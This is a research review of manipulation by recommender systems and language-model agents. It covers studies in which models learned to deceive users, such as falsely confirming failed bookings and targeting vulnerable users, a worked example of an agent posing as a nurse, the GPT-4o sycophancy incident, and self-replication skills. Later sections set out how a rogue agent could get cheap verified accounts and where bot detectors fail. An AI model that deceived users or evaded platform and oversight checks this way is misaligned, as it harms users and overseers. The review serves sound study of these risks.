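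The system spent roughly the first quarter of the series learning what left-wing users liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. By the second half these users had become more left-wing, and the system showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it could not polarise in the simulation, got the articles they preferred. The strategy also carried over to users the system had not been trained on.

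The harmful strategy earned only slightly more clicks than a crude rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the best source so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the harmful strategy when a harmless one did about as well. But they deliberately chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy, however slight its advantage. Large commercial systems use approximate methods without that guarantee and might never find so small a gain among millions of posts and users.

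One possible solution is to reward the system according to a fixed model of the user's tastes, so that it gets no reward for changing her actual tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the model would become outdated. A user who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting a feed based on her old interests.

### Estimating a change in taste before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed that companies predict such changes before launching a new system. Companies already have logs of what people saw and chose. The researchers train a model on these logs to infer how tastes change in response to recommendations, then let simulated users interact with the new system to see how their tastes change.

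Someone still has to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, rather than defining which changes are good. One is no change, and another is whatever change would happen under random recommendations, which they use as a stand-in for natural development. They then estimate how much a user would have valued the items she chose if her tastes had stayed the same or had developed under random recommendations. The further this value falls below her actual engagement, the more suspicious the system looks.

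In their simulation, the long-horizon system earned 7.49 units of engagement per user, compared with 5.71 for a one-step system. But its choices were worth −0.08 when judged by users' original tastes, compared with 1.99 for the one-step system. The one-step system had pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. Adding the two safe-shift measures to the long-horizon system's objective raised its value by original tastes to 6.21 and lowered engagement to 5.28.

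The paper calls that loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, and it leaves the company with less engagement than the plain one-step system would. A platform funded by advertising would need some other reason to accept the loss. The method is also cautious by design and can penalise good changes. A person whose feed got her interested in astronomy would count as shifted, since random posts probably wouldn't have had that effect.

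The simulation shows that the method can work, but not that real feeds need it. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users so that certain tastes made their choices more consistent. A system could therefore score higher by shifting users toward those tastes, and the researchers acknowledge choosing a set-up in which it would do so. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much real systems manipulate users' preferences.

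### More clicks, fewer favourites

A recommender can get more clicks by understanding people better or by exploiting their weaknesses, so the usual measures can't distinguish the two. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) tried to separate them in *Understanding or Manipulation*. They first had simulated users rate every item on its own, before any recommender could influence them, and labelled each user's top-rated items as favourites. They then measured how often users clicked and what share of clicks went to favourites. If clicks rise while that share falls, they count the system as manipulative.

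A ranked list can change what users click without changing their tastes. In one experiment, users chose between ways of travelling. Placing an option next to a similar but slightly slower and more expensive one made it look like a better deal, which psychologists call the decoy effect. Moving such a pair to the top of the list raised the click rate from 25.6% to 26.4% and cut the favourite option's share of clicks from 50% to 24%.

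In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues simulated users over several rounds, with a user model from a benchmark fitted to records of players of NetEase's games. A system that always ranked items by users' initial tastes got clicks on 43.8% of recommendations, nearly all of them on favourites. A reinforcement-learning system that maximised clicks reached 55.2%, but only 57% of its clicks went to favourites. The researchers also scored how far users' lists of favourites had changed by the end, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). The reinforcement-learning system scored 0.77, but the system that only served initial tastes scored 0.65, so most of the change happened without any attempt to win extra clicks. A platform that reported only the 0.77 would make its ranking look far more manipulative than the comparison supports.

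The training data mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary ranking models on logs from the click-maximising system, the models learned part of its behaviour, and those that used recent clicks learned more of it. When the logs came mostly from the system that served users' initial tastes, the models that used recent clicks learned less of it than the others. A company that replaces a manipulative system with a simpler one could therefore still carry over some of the manipulation by training the new system on the old one's logs.

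Zhu and colleagues studied only models of users, some of them built from records of real behaviour, but conclude that recommenders can manipulate "real users". A model fitted to clicks may accurately predict a person's next click but not how their tastes develop over a year.

### Do feeds make people more predictable?

Stuart Russell has made the best-known argument that this happens on real platforms. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, he argues that a reinforcement-learning recommender might choose posts for their long-term influence on a user as well as for her current interests. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), which Russell co-wrote, gives "changing preferences in ways that make users more predictable" as an example of manipulation.

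A system that maximises clicks benefits from a user who reliably clicks something the platform has plenty of, like the keen user in the two-step example, who clicks E nine times out of ten. Predictability isn't valuable in itself, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing. Russell's argument is sound for a system that plans ahead, can change people's tastes, and gains by doing so, but it is an open question whether real feeds meet those conditions.

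Some companies were using long-horizon methods commercially by 2022. Carroll and colleagues named YouTube and Meta among the leaders of work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and said it had significantly improved real-world performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook had begun to integrate such systems, but one of the two Facebook papers they cite is about how often to deliver a product to people, not how to order a feed. X's published formula includes only immediate responses. This evidence doesn't establish how much of any feed long-horizon methods control today or how far ahead they optimize.

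Studies of YouTube's recommendations disagree. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that found filter bubbles, especially for right-leaning users. Another, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, examined about 800 political channels and found that recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral ones over radical ones. A third found that following successive recommendations tended to lead from sad videos towards happier ones. These results don't look like a uniform push towards extremes, but records of recommendations alone can't show whether viewers' tastes changed.

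The largest experiments on people took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting users from the normal ranking to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

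But their political attitudes did not change. The Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reports the same outcome for related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. Garcia (2023) concluded in a Nature commentary on this research, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, that the results show the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing news-feed algorithms.

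These findings count against the idea that a feed's ranking has a large and quickly reversible effect on political attitudes. They are weaker evidence about slow change. The participants had already been using the platforms, and if a feed had shaped their views over several years, a different feed during one campaign might not undo that. The chronological feed also showed Facebook users less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and the effects of those changes could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues, who changed the ranking of only antidemocratic and hostile posts, found a small effect on people's feelings towards the other party within ten days.

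A 2025 PNAS paper by Liu and colleagues also found that short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation. This is further evidence against fast and dramatic conversions, but the study doesn't test the effects of longer exposure either.

None of the experiments on people measured predictability, so Russell's own claim remains largely untested. A company could test it by keeping a random group of new users on a chronological feed for a year or two and giving the rest its normal ranking. It could then show both groups the same random selection of posts and check which group's clicks its models predicted better. If each group were tested on its usual feed instead, users of the ranked feed might look more predictable only because it showed them things they already liked.

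### Echo chambers on a very simple platform

If users end up in like-minded groups, a long-horizon recommender may not be the cause. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal social network whose simulated users, each a large language model playing a distinct persona, could post, repost and follow one another. The network developed echo chambers because users followed others like themselves. A small elite received most of the attention, and politically extreme users gained disproportionate influence.

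This is a feedback loop in the network itself. Whom a user follows affects what she sees and reposts, and her reposts help others decide whom to follow. The loop can run without a system that plans how to change users' tastes, though the experiment doesn't show that such planning is harmless where it exists. An echo chamber can also form without changing its members' opinions, because people with fixed views can sort themselves into groups.

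Simulated users of this kind also need checking against real ones. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) did this for a different question, exposing 13,835 simulated users to real posts from X and testing ways to get them to engage with verified news. Adding news posts had an effect in the same direction as in a similar experiment on people, and about as large relative to the amount of news added. That is encouraging, but engagement with news over 20 steps is easier to imitate than the growth of a political network.

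Another weakness of simulating users with language models is that the models learn from human writing, including posts from existing platforms. The simulated users may follow like-minded accounts because real people picked up that habit on feeds that rewarded it. The simulation would then contain the influence it was meant to leave out. If Larooij and Törnberg's result does hold for people, though, an outsider can't conclude that a platform's ranking system produced an echo chamber just because the platform has one.

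## How language-model agents learn to manipulate without instructions

Unlike a recommender system, a language-model agent writes its own posts, so it can flatter a reader, leave out an awkward fact or claim to be somebody it isn't. It can do this without being told to. Its developer may have trained it on people's approval, and people sometimes approve of misleading answers. Its operator may have given it a harmless goal that deception happens to serve. Or its responses to other agents may produce collective behavior that none of their operators asked for. The evidence is strongest for training on approval, because it has already gone wrong in a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

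### Training on approval

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning based on ratings of its answers. Paid raters supply many of these ratings, but users also supply them by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-up is only a proxy for a good answer. Users may reward a bad answer because they can't check it or because it tells them what they hoped to hear.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users who approved or disapproved of its answers. They then retrained it to make approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because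 they couldn't see the error message and disliked hearing about it. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for conversations like the ones about drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-style conversations with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and appropriate advice to everyone else. It told the groups apart from background details about each user, even when those details didn't describe anyone as gullible. Targeting earns the most reward because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%.

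Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Those tests don't reproduce the cues that trigger the harmful answers. A random sample of 50 of the model's conversations would include, on average, one with a susceptible user.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations in the booking task, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's test scores but did not reduce the harm much.

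The simulated users approved of harmful advice because the researchers had prompted them to. The experiment therefore shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how many real people give it. It also doesn't show manipulation that unfolds over months. When the researchers optimised over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two steps.

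### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally ran something close to this experiment on real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

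The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company didn't publish a version of the model trained without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy.

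The checks before release failed much as one would expect from the findings of Williams and colleagues. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. That trial measured approval, so it could hardly reveal that the model was winning approval through sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well.

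Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI wanted its model to fuel anybody's anger. The sycophancy was emergent, but staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while, and the company decided to release the model because it trusted the quantitative results over the testers' warnings. OpenAI has since said it will let such concerns block a release even when user trials look good.

### Competing for an audience

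An agent that posts publicly has to attract readers as well as please them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. In the social media task, a model wrote competing posts about the same news article. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different biographies, and each picked the post they preferred. The researchers trained the model to imitate the winning posts and, in one version of the method, to also predict the readers' stated reasons.

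The most striking result came from training Qwen on the readers' reasons. Its posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, even though the model was instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou correctly report the rise in disinformation as a 188.6% increase, but it amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Their disinformation label also covers small errors, such as a trained model writing that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

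The same training also made Llama's posts more popular, by 2.4 percentage points, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. A model can evidently gain readers without making more things up. For election campaigns, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models. Llama had the 4.9% gain, while the rise in disinformation came from a version of Qwen that gained only half as much vote share.

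El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and education instead of biographies. Disinformation on social media again rose, by 77%, when Qwen trained on readers' reasons, but it fell in the other three combinations of model and method. False claims about products and populist language in campaign statements increased with both audiences. Competition for approval can therefore make a model less honest, but how much seems to depend on the model, the task and the readers.

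El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, close to the gain in simulation. The researchers did not test social media posts this way, and they acknowledge that real readers may know the facts and punish a model for making things up.

### Deception as a means to a harmless goal

An agent may also deceive people without having learned to from human approval. Suppose an operator tells an agent to collect signatures for keeping the town's hospital open, and the agent can message 1,000 residents. If it says it is an AI, 50 of them will sign, but 80 will sign if it claims to be a nurse at the hospital. The operator asked only for signatures, so an agent that picks the plan it expects to get the most will pose as a nurse. Deception is then instrumentally useful, meaning useful only as a means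 to another goal, and the agent doesn't need any wish to harm or mislead people.

The risk of getting caught doesn't necessarily change this. Let p be the probability that the platform removes the false nurse before she sends a message. The lie then yields 80 × (1 − p) signatures on average, so it remains the better plan as long as p is below 0.375, where the average falls to 50. The agent would also gain from lowering p, which makes concealment useful even though the operator never asked for it.

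These rates are invented, and the argument shows only that deception can help an agent reach its goal. A well-trained agent may treat lying as bad in itself, or never consider it. The operator can also forbid lying. Lies can work poorly over time, since a resident who discovers that the nurse doesn't exist will warn the neighbours. The argument is most convincing when the operator measures success narrowly, telling the truth would make that success less likely, and nobody can easily check what the agent says.

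The failed bookings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues met all of these conditions. The task was harmless, and nobody wanted the user to end up without a ticket. But the model had learned to lie over several rounds of training on approval, so the case doesn't show that an agent would work out the same lie from its goal alone. The assistant that took somebody else's place in a gym class comes closer to showing this, though it isn't clear that it deceived anyone.

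### Agents responding to other agents

Groups of agents can also develop habits that no single operator chose. Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in January 2026. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compiles the records of 148,335 agents from the site's first month, including about a million posts and three million comments.

Feng and colleagues first asked whether upvotes made agents post more. For each agent, they found its most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came later. The share averaged about 60% for the agents with the most karma, a running score of approval, and about 35% for agents in the middle of the karma ranking. They conclude that agents, especially popular ones, respond strongly to social rewards.

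That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports. If an agent makes three posts and its best one falls at random, on average a third of its posts will come afterwards. With more posts, the expected share approaches a half. Popular agents probably post more, so some of the difference would appear even if agents ignored upvotes. This effect can't produce a share of 60%, but an agent whose best post happened to come early would have more time to post afterwards.

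Agents also drifted from their personas, the descriptions of themselves on their profiles. Feng and colleagues used software to score how similar agents' posts were in meaning to their personas. Of 9,214 agents with enough data, 71% wrote posts less similar to their persona after their most upvoted post than before it, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But similarity declined during agents' first week in any case, and 57.2% of all posts in the data were formulaic entries for minting a crypto token, most of them made on a single day. An agent that started posting these entries after its most upvoted post would seem to have abandoned its persona, even if upvotes didn't cause the change.

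Hostile comments clustered within threads. When a post attacked another agent, 13.7% of the comments under it were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but a divisive topic could also have provoked each hostile comment separately. The agents were much less quarrelsome than people on Reddit, and most hostile comments got no reply. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) classified 6.7 million Moltbook comments by a different method and found conflict in only 0.01% of the relations between messages.

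Zerhoudi and colleagues also found a simpler cause for much of what agents did on Moltbook. Agents that joined the site fetched a checklist from its server every 30 minutes and carried it out. Using archived copies, the researchers found that the site's instructions changed six times in 40 days. New posting limits changed agents' behaviour immediately, but advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. The agents kept no memory between sessions, so it is harder to see how past upvotes could have shaped their behaviour.

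Thousands of agents might therefore change their behavior on the same day because somebody edited one file. An observer who couldn't see the file could easily mistake this for spontaneous coordination, especially since people were personally directing some of the agents.

### What simulated agents can and can't show

Researchers control every instruction in a simulation, so they can rule out hidden ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which simulated agents organised social events and coordinated plans without being explicitly programmed to. Agents in an influence operation, in which many accounts push the same message, might coordinate similarly. If each agent can see which posts do well, they might start reposting one another and copying wording without being assigned roles.

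But somebody has to give such agents a campaign to run. If researchers tell 50 simulated agents to promote a candidate, the teamwork may be emergent, but the researchers chose the aim, as a real operator would. Simulated coordination is good evidence that an operator may not need to manage a campaign closely, but poor evidence that agents would start one.

Researchers also tend to build simulations that bring out social behaviour, by giving agents goals, memories and relationships. Moltbook's agents had much less of this, and 91.4% of those that wrote posts never returned to their own threads. A simulation can establish that certain conditions are enough to produce an effect, but not how common those conditions are on a real platform or whether moderators would remove the accounts first. El and Zou acknowledge that language models used as simulated readers may prefer writing that resembles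 their own, so a post that does well with simulated readers may have little appeal to people.

### Chatbot personas that users spread

Some manipulation might not need an agent with its own accounts, because people would post for it. In September 2025, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described chatbot characters that seemed to recruit their users. The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* summarises the idea as "Spiral Personas" that spread between users and models through "seeds, spores, and behavioral manipulation". A user grows attached to a character and publishes texts on its behalf, and other people's chatbots pick up the character from those texts.

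Chatbot characters that inspire users to post about them could become more common, whether or not any model had a goal of spreading, because they would leave more text behind than others. Training on approval might contribute by producing chatbots that tell users they are special.

The evidence is what people have posted online. Lopez went through a year of public material, according to *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical response that still praises the work. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which draws on at least hundreds of Reddit accounts, also reports people posting on behalf of AIs.

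It is much less certain that the chatbots caused these patterns. People have always formed groups around shared stories and copied each other's language, and a chatbot that follows its user's lead would join in. Lopez argued in a comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that users act partly out of an inflated sense of importance that the AI created and reinforced, and that a persona can be parasitic even if its user consents. Public posts can't establish the first, causal claim because they rarely include whole conversations and leave out people who lost interest. Lopez also considers heavy drug use and mental illness among the strongest predictors, but testing that would require a comparison with other chatbot users.

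*Persona Parasitology* fairly criticizes the language of parasites for mostly describing the phenomenon so far, and discusses what it predicts. One possible test would be to give some new chatbots a persona's texts and others equally mystical texts by people, and have the same neutral script reply to both groups. If only the persona's texts led chatbots to ask for help spreading them, Lopez's hypothesis would look much stronger. Until somebody runs this test, it remains an interesting hypothesis about posts that have a more ordinary explanation.

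### How persuasive the models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI can persuade people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers instructed leading models to change people's minds on British policy issues and compared them with human persuaders. Because the models were told to persuade, the results don't show whether they would try to do so uninstructed.

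The models were more persuasive than every group of people tested. Elite debaters, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

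Most of the advantage seems to come from how much text the models produce. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Training a model to persuade people might therefore do little to keep it truthful.

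The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

The participants were also paid, and their private conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. People scrolling through a feed give most posts a few seconds, and an agent that writes short replies at a human pace gives up the volume that made the models so effective. It could still write to far more people than a debater could. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive ability doesn't guarantee reach, because platforms control access through authentication and verification. An agent would need to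 get and keep accounts that could pass those checks.

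## What an agent needs to keep accounts running, and how well it would be detected

Even a very persuasive agent needs a computer to run on and money to pay for it. It also needs accounts that the platform accepts, a believable persona for each one, and replacements for any that moderators remove. How hard these are to get depends mostly on whether the agent still has an operator. In the hospital example, the agent that attacked councillors was using its operator's computer and money, so it only had to get extra accounts. An agent whose operator had tried to shut it down would have to get everything itself.

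### Computing power and money

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured some of the skills a fully independent agent would need. Its RepliBench tasks cover what an AI system would have to do to copy itself and keep the copies running, such as buying computing time from a cloud provider or passing financial services' identity checks. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

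Those are success rates on separate tasks, but a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If each of four steps had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The models were also best at the early steps, obtaining computing power and money. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines, which an agent would need to do to run accounts for months.

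The Institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed at this in real conditions, which are harder than its simplified tasks. It added in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself across the internet, or would spontaneously try to. These conclusions cover models released up to October 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

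If the agent uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, everything it writes passes through them, and the developer can cut the agent off. Nobody can withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded. The Institute cites outside estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap has held, open models matched the best closed models of summer 2025 by about spring 2026.

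### Accounts that pass the checks

Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message. This is meant to tie each account to a real phone, but some businesses sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in Science, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

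Verifying an account costs little in most of the countries listed here. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Japan ($4.93) and Australia ($3.24) were much more expensive because of SIM card costs and photo ID rules. Worldwide, a verification cost about $0.10 for X or Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

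At the average American price, verifying a hundred accounts would cost $26. But verification only gets an account opened, and it sometimes fails. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. They attribute much of the difference to the type of phone number, since many platforms now block some types. At a 21% success rate, each account takes about five attempts. That is still cheap, but some platforms ban the internet address a failed registration came from.

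Prices are also a clue to who the customers are. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another's election. They suspect that influence operations drove up demand. This is plausible, but we can't tell from prices what buyers did with the accounts.

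So the price of verification is hardly an obstacle for a rogue agent with even a small budget. The agent would still need a payment method that a vendor accepts, and it would have to keep the accounts once it had them.

### Personas and bans

Language models can easily write in character, but an account that talks to the same people for months also needs a record of what it has told them. An account that claims to be a nurse with two children in March can't claim to be a childless accountant in May. Moltbook's agents, which had no such record, often drifted from their personas. This is a modest obstacle, because an operator can give an agent somewhere to store notes.

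Bans are a bigger problem for an agent that needs to persist, because even a small daily risk of removal adds up. If a platform had a 2% chance of removing a given fake account on any day (an invented figure), half of such accounts would be gone after about 34 days, and only 16% would last 90 days.

The agent could replace a banned account for a few cents, but the new one would have no followers, reputation or history. Linked accounts also tend to be banned together. If 20 accounts follow one another and post about the same things, a moderator who finds one may find the rest within the hour. Using many accounts therefore reduces the agent's risk of losing its whole presence to one unlucky ban, but makes it more likely that a single investigation will remove them all.

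### What readers notice

Human readers have done little to stop AI accounts, even on a forum where people read comments closely. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-generated comments in these debates from dozens of accounts without telling anyone on the forum (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The accounts' invented identities included a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*).

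The Decoder counted 1,783 comments, which earned 137 "deltas", the symbol users award to comments that changed or seriously challenged their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the team claimed in its draft that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the team decided not to publish the results, so this claim deserves less weight than the raw counts.

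The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in late April, after it had ended, and called it unauthorised and wrong. The university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported.

The experiment is good evidence that AI-written personas can take part successfully in discussions with attentive readers for months. It is weaker evidence about autonomous agents, because human researchers reviewed the comments before posting them and could have caught mistakes that would have exposed the accounts. Deltas don't measure detection, since a user may suspect that a commenter is an AI and still find the argument convincing.

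In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues showed 1,095 people discussion threads and asked them to pick out the replies written by AI bots. The participants knew that bots were present but were right only 42% of the time. The threads came from an earlier experiment in which the human writers also played assigned personas, described in the same form as the bots' instructions. People playing a part may sound less human, so the test was probably harder than judging real posts.

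*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) compared real Reddit conversations with conversations of the same length that a language model wrote in response to the same posts. The 203 participants saw the two side by side and identified the human conversation 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were right more often when the AI conversation came from GPT-4o (66%) than when it came from Llama 3 70B, an open model (56%). Those who did best often said that the AI conversations lacked sarcasm and humour or were too formal. Longer conversations weren't reliably easier to judge.

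Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may be harder to spot. The participants also had an advantage over ordinary users, because they knew some of the text came from an AI and were looking for it. But an ordinary user can read months of an account's posts, which might reveal contradictions that a single thread doesn't.

### What detection software looks for

Platforms and outside researchers use software that examines an account's features, its text, its timing and its similarity to other accounts.

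A language model can quickly rewrite a post, but it can't change an account's age. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how well bots can be detected from account features, which include age, number of followers and how much of the profile is filled in. The (study) data covered 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. Katyal measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Account features alone reached 0.977, compared with 0.830 for text features. When Katyal made the bots' posts more like human ones, the text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785 on the accounts held back for testing.

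The features detector could not have been affected by the altered posts, because it does not use posts as input. Its high score is also partly due to an unusual sample. Among the human accounts, 46% had a verified badge and a typical follower count was near 10,000, compared with fewer than 200 for the bots. Bots are easier to distinguish from prominent accounts like these than from those of ordinary users. The bots were also old and were not run by language models, and Katyal acknowledges that his test did not cover stolen accounts or accounts that someone had patiently built up.

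Text detectors look for statistical patterns typical of machine writing, but these are hard to find in short posts. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that seemed to use ChatGPT. The best text classifiers of the time couldn't distinguish them from human accounts. Radivojevic and colleagues note that the network was discovered only because some accounts accidentally posted text revealing that a language model had written it. A better-run network might have gone unnoticed, so researchers may know about only the careless botnets.

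Using another language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) tested this on transcripts of a game in which schoolchildren tried to work out which players were AIs. The models did better than chance but well below human level, and giving them more dialogue often didn't help or made them do worse. A group game differs from a social network, but the result gives little reason to expect that language models would easily solve detection there.

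Timing covers when an account posts and the order of its actions. Automated accounts may post at regular intervals or repeat the same sequence of posts, reposts and replies. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures repetition by writing an account's actions as a string of letters and compressing it. The more repetitive the string, the more it shrinks. However, a person who schedules posts in advance may also have a strong pattern, and an agent that responds to events may have none.

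Coordination detectors compare accounts to find groups whose posts are more alike than independent users' posts would be. Such patterns exposed the accounts that Yang and Menczer studied. But fans, activists and newsrooms also post similar things at the same time, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses the need to distinguish intentional coordination from emergent collective behaviour. It also cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. A detector may therefore correctly identify a group of accounts without showing whether anyone directed it.

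### How accurate the newest detectors are

Bot detectors usually work better when they combine several kinds of evidence. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, reports that detectors combining text, images, timing and records of who interacts with whom have gained up to 9 percentage points in F1 on a standard benchmark. F1 combines the share of bots that a detector finds with the share of flagged accounts that are actually bots.

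Wang and colleagues report the highest recent accuracy in detecting accounts run by language models. Their detector, which combines profile information, patterns of activity and the results of two AI-text detectors, classified 98.46% of accounts correctly in one dataset and 97.50% in another. Older detectors were much less consistent. One scored 97% on the first dataset and 65.5% on the second.

These results are less reassuring than they look. The first dataset contains the 1,140 bots from Yang and Menczer's botnet, so the detector was trained on some members of one network and tested on others. The human accounts came from several earlier research collections, including one from the 2018 American midterm elections, so the detector may have learned to tell the collections apart as well as to tell bots from people. The bots in the second dataset came from a simulation.

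When Wang and colleagues used profile information alone, accuracy stayed the same on the first dataset and rose to 99% on the second. Tweets alone gave about 80% on both, while activity alone gave 88% on the first but only 55% on the second. These results support Katyal's view that profiles are more useful than text. But a rogue agent using its operator's long-established account would have a real person's profile, removing the detector's best evidence.

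### Why most flagged accounts can be human

Even a detector that performs as advertised can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 1% of 10,000 accounts are automated, and a detector flags 90% of automated accounts (its sensitivity) and 5% of human ones (its false-positive rate). It would flag 90 of the 100 automated accounts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged accounts would be automated.

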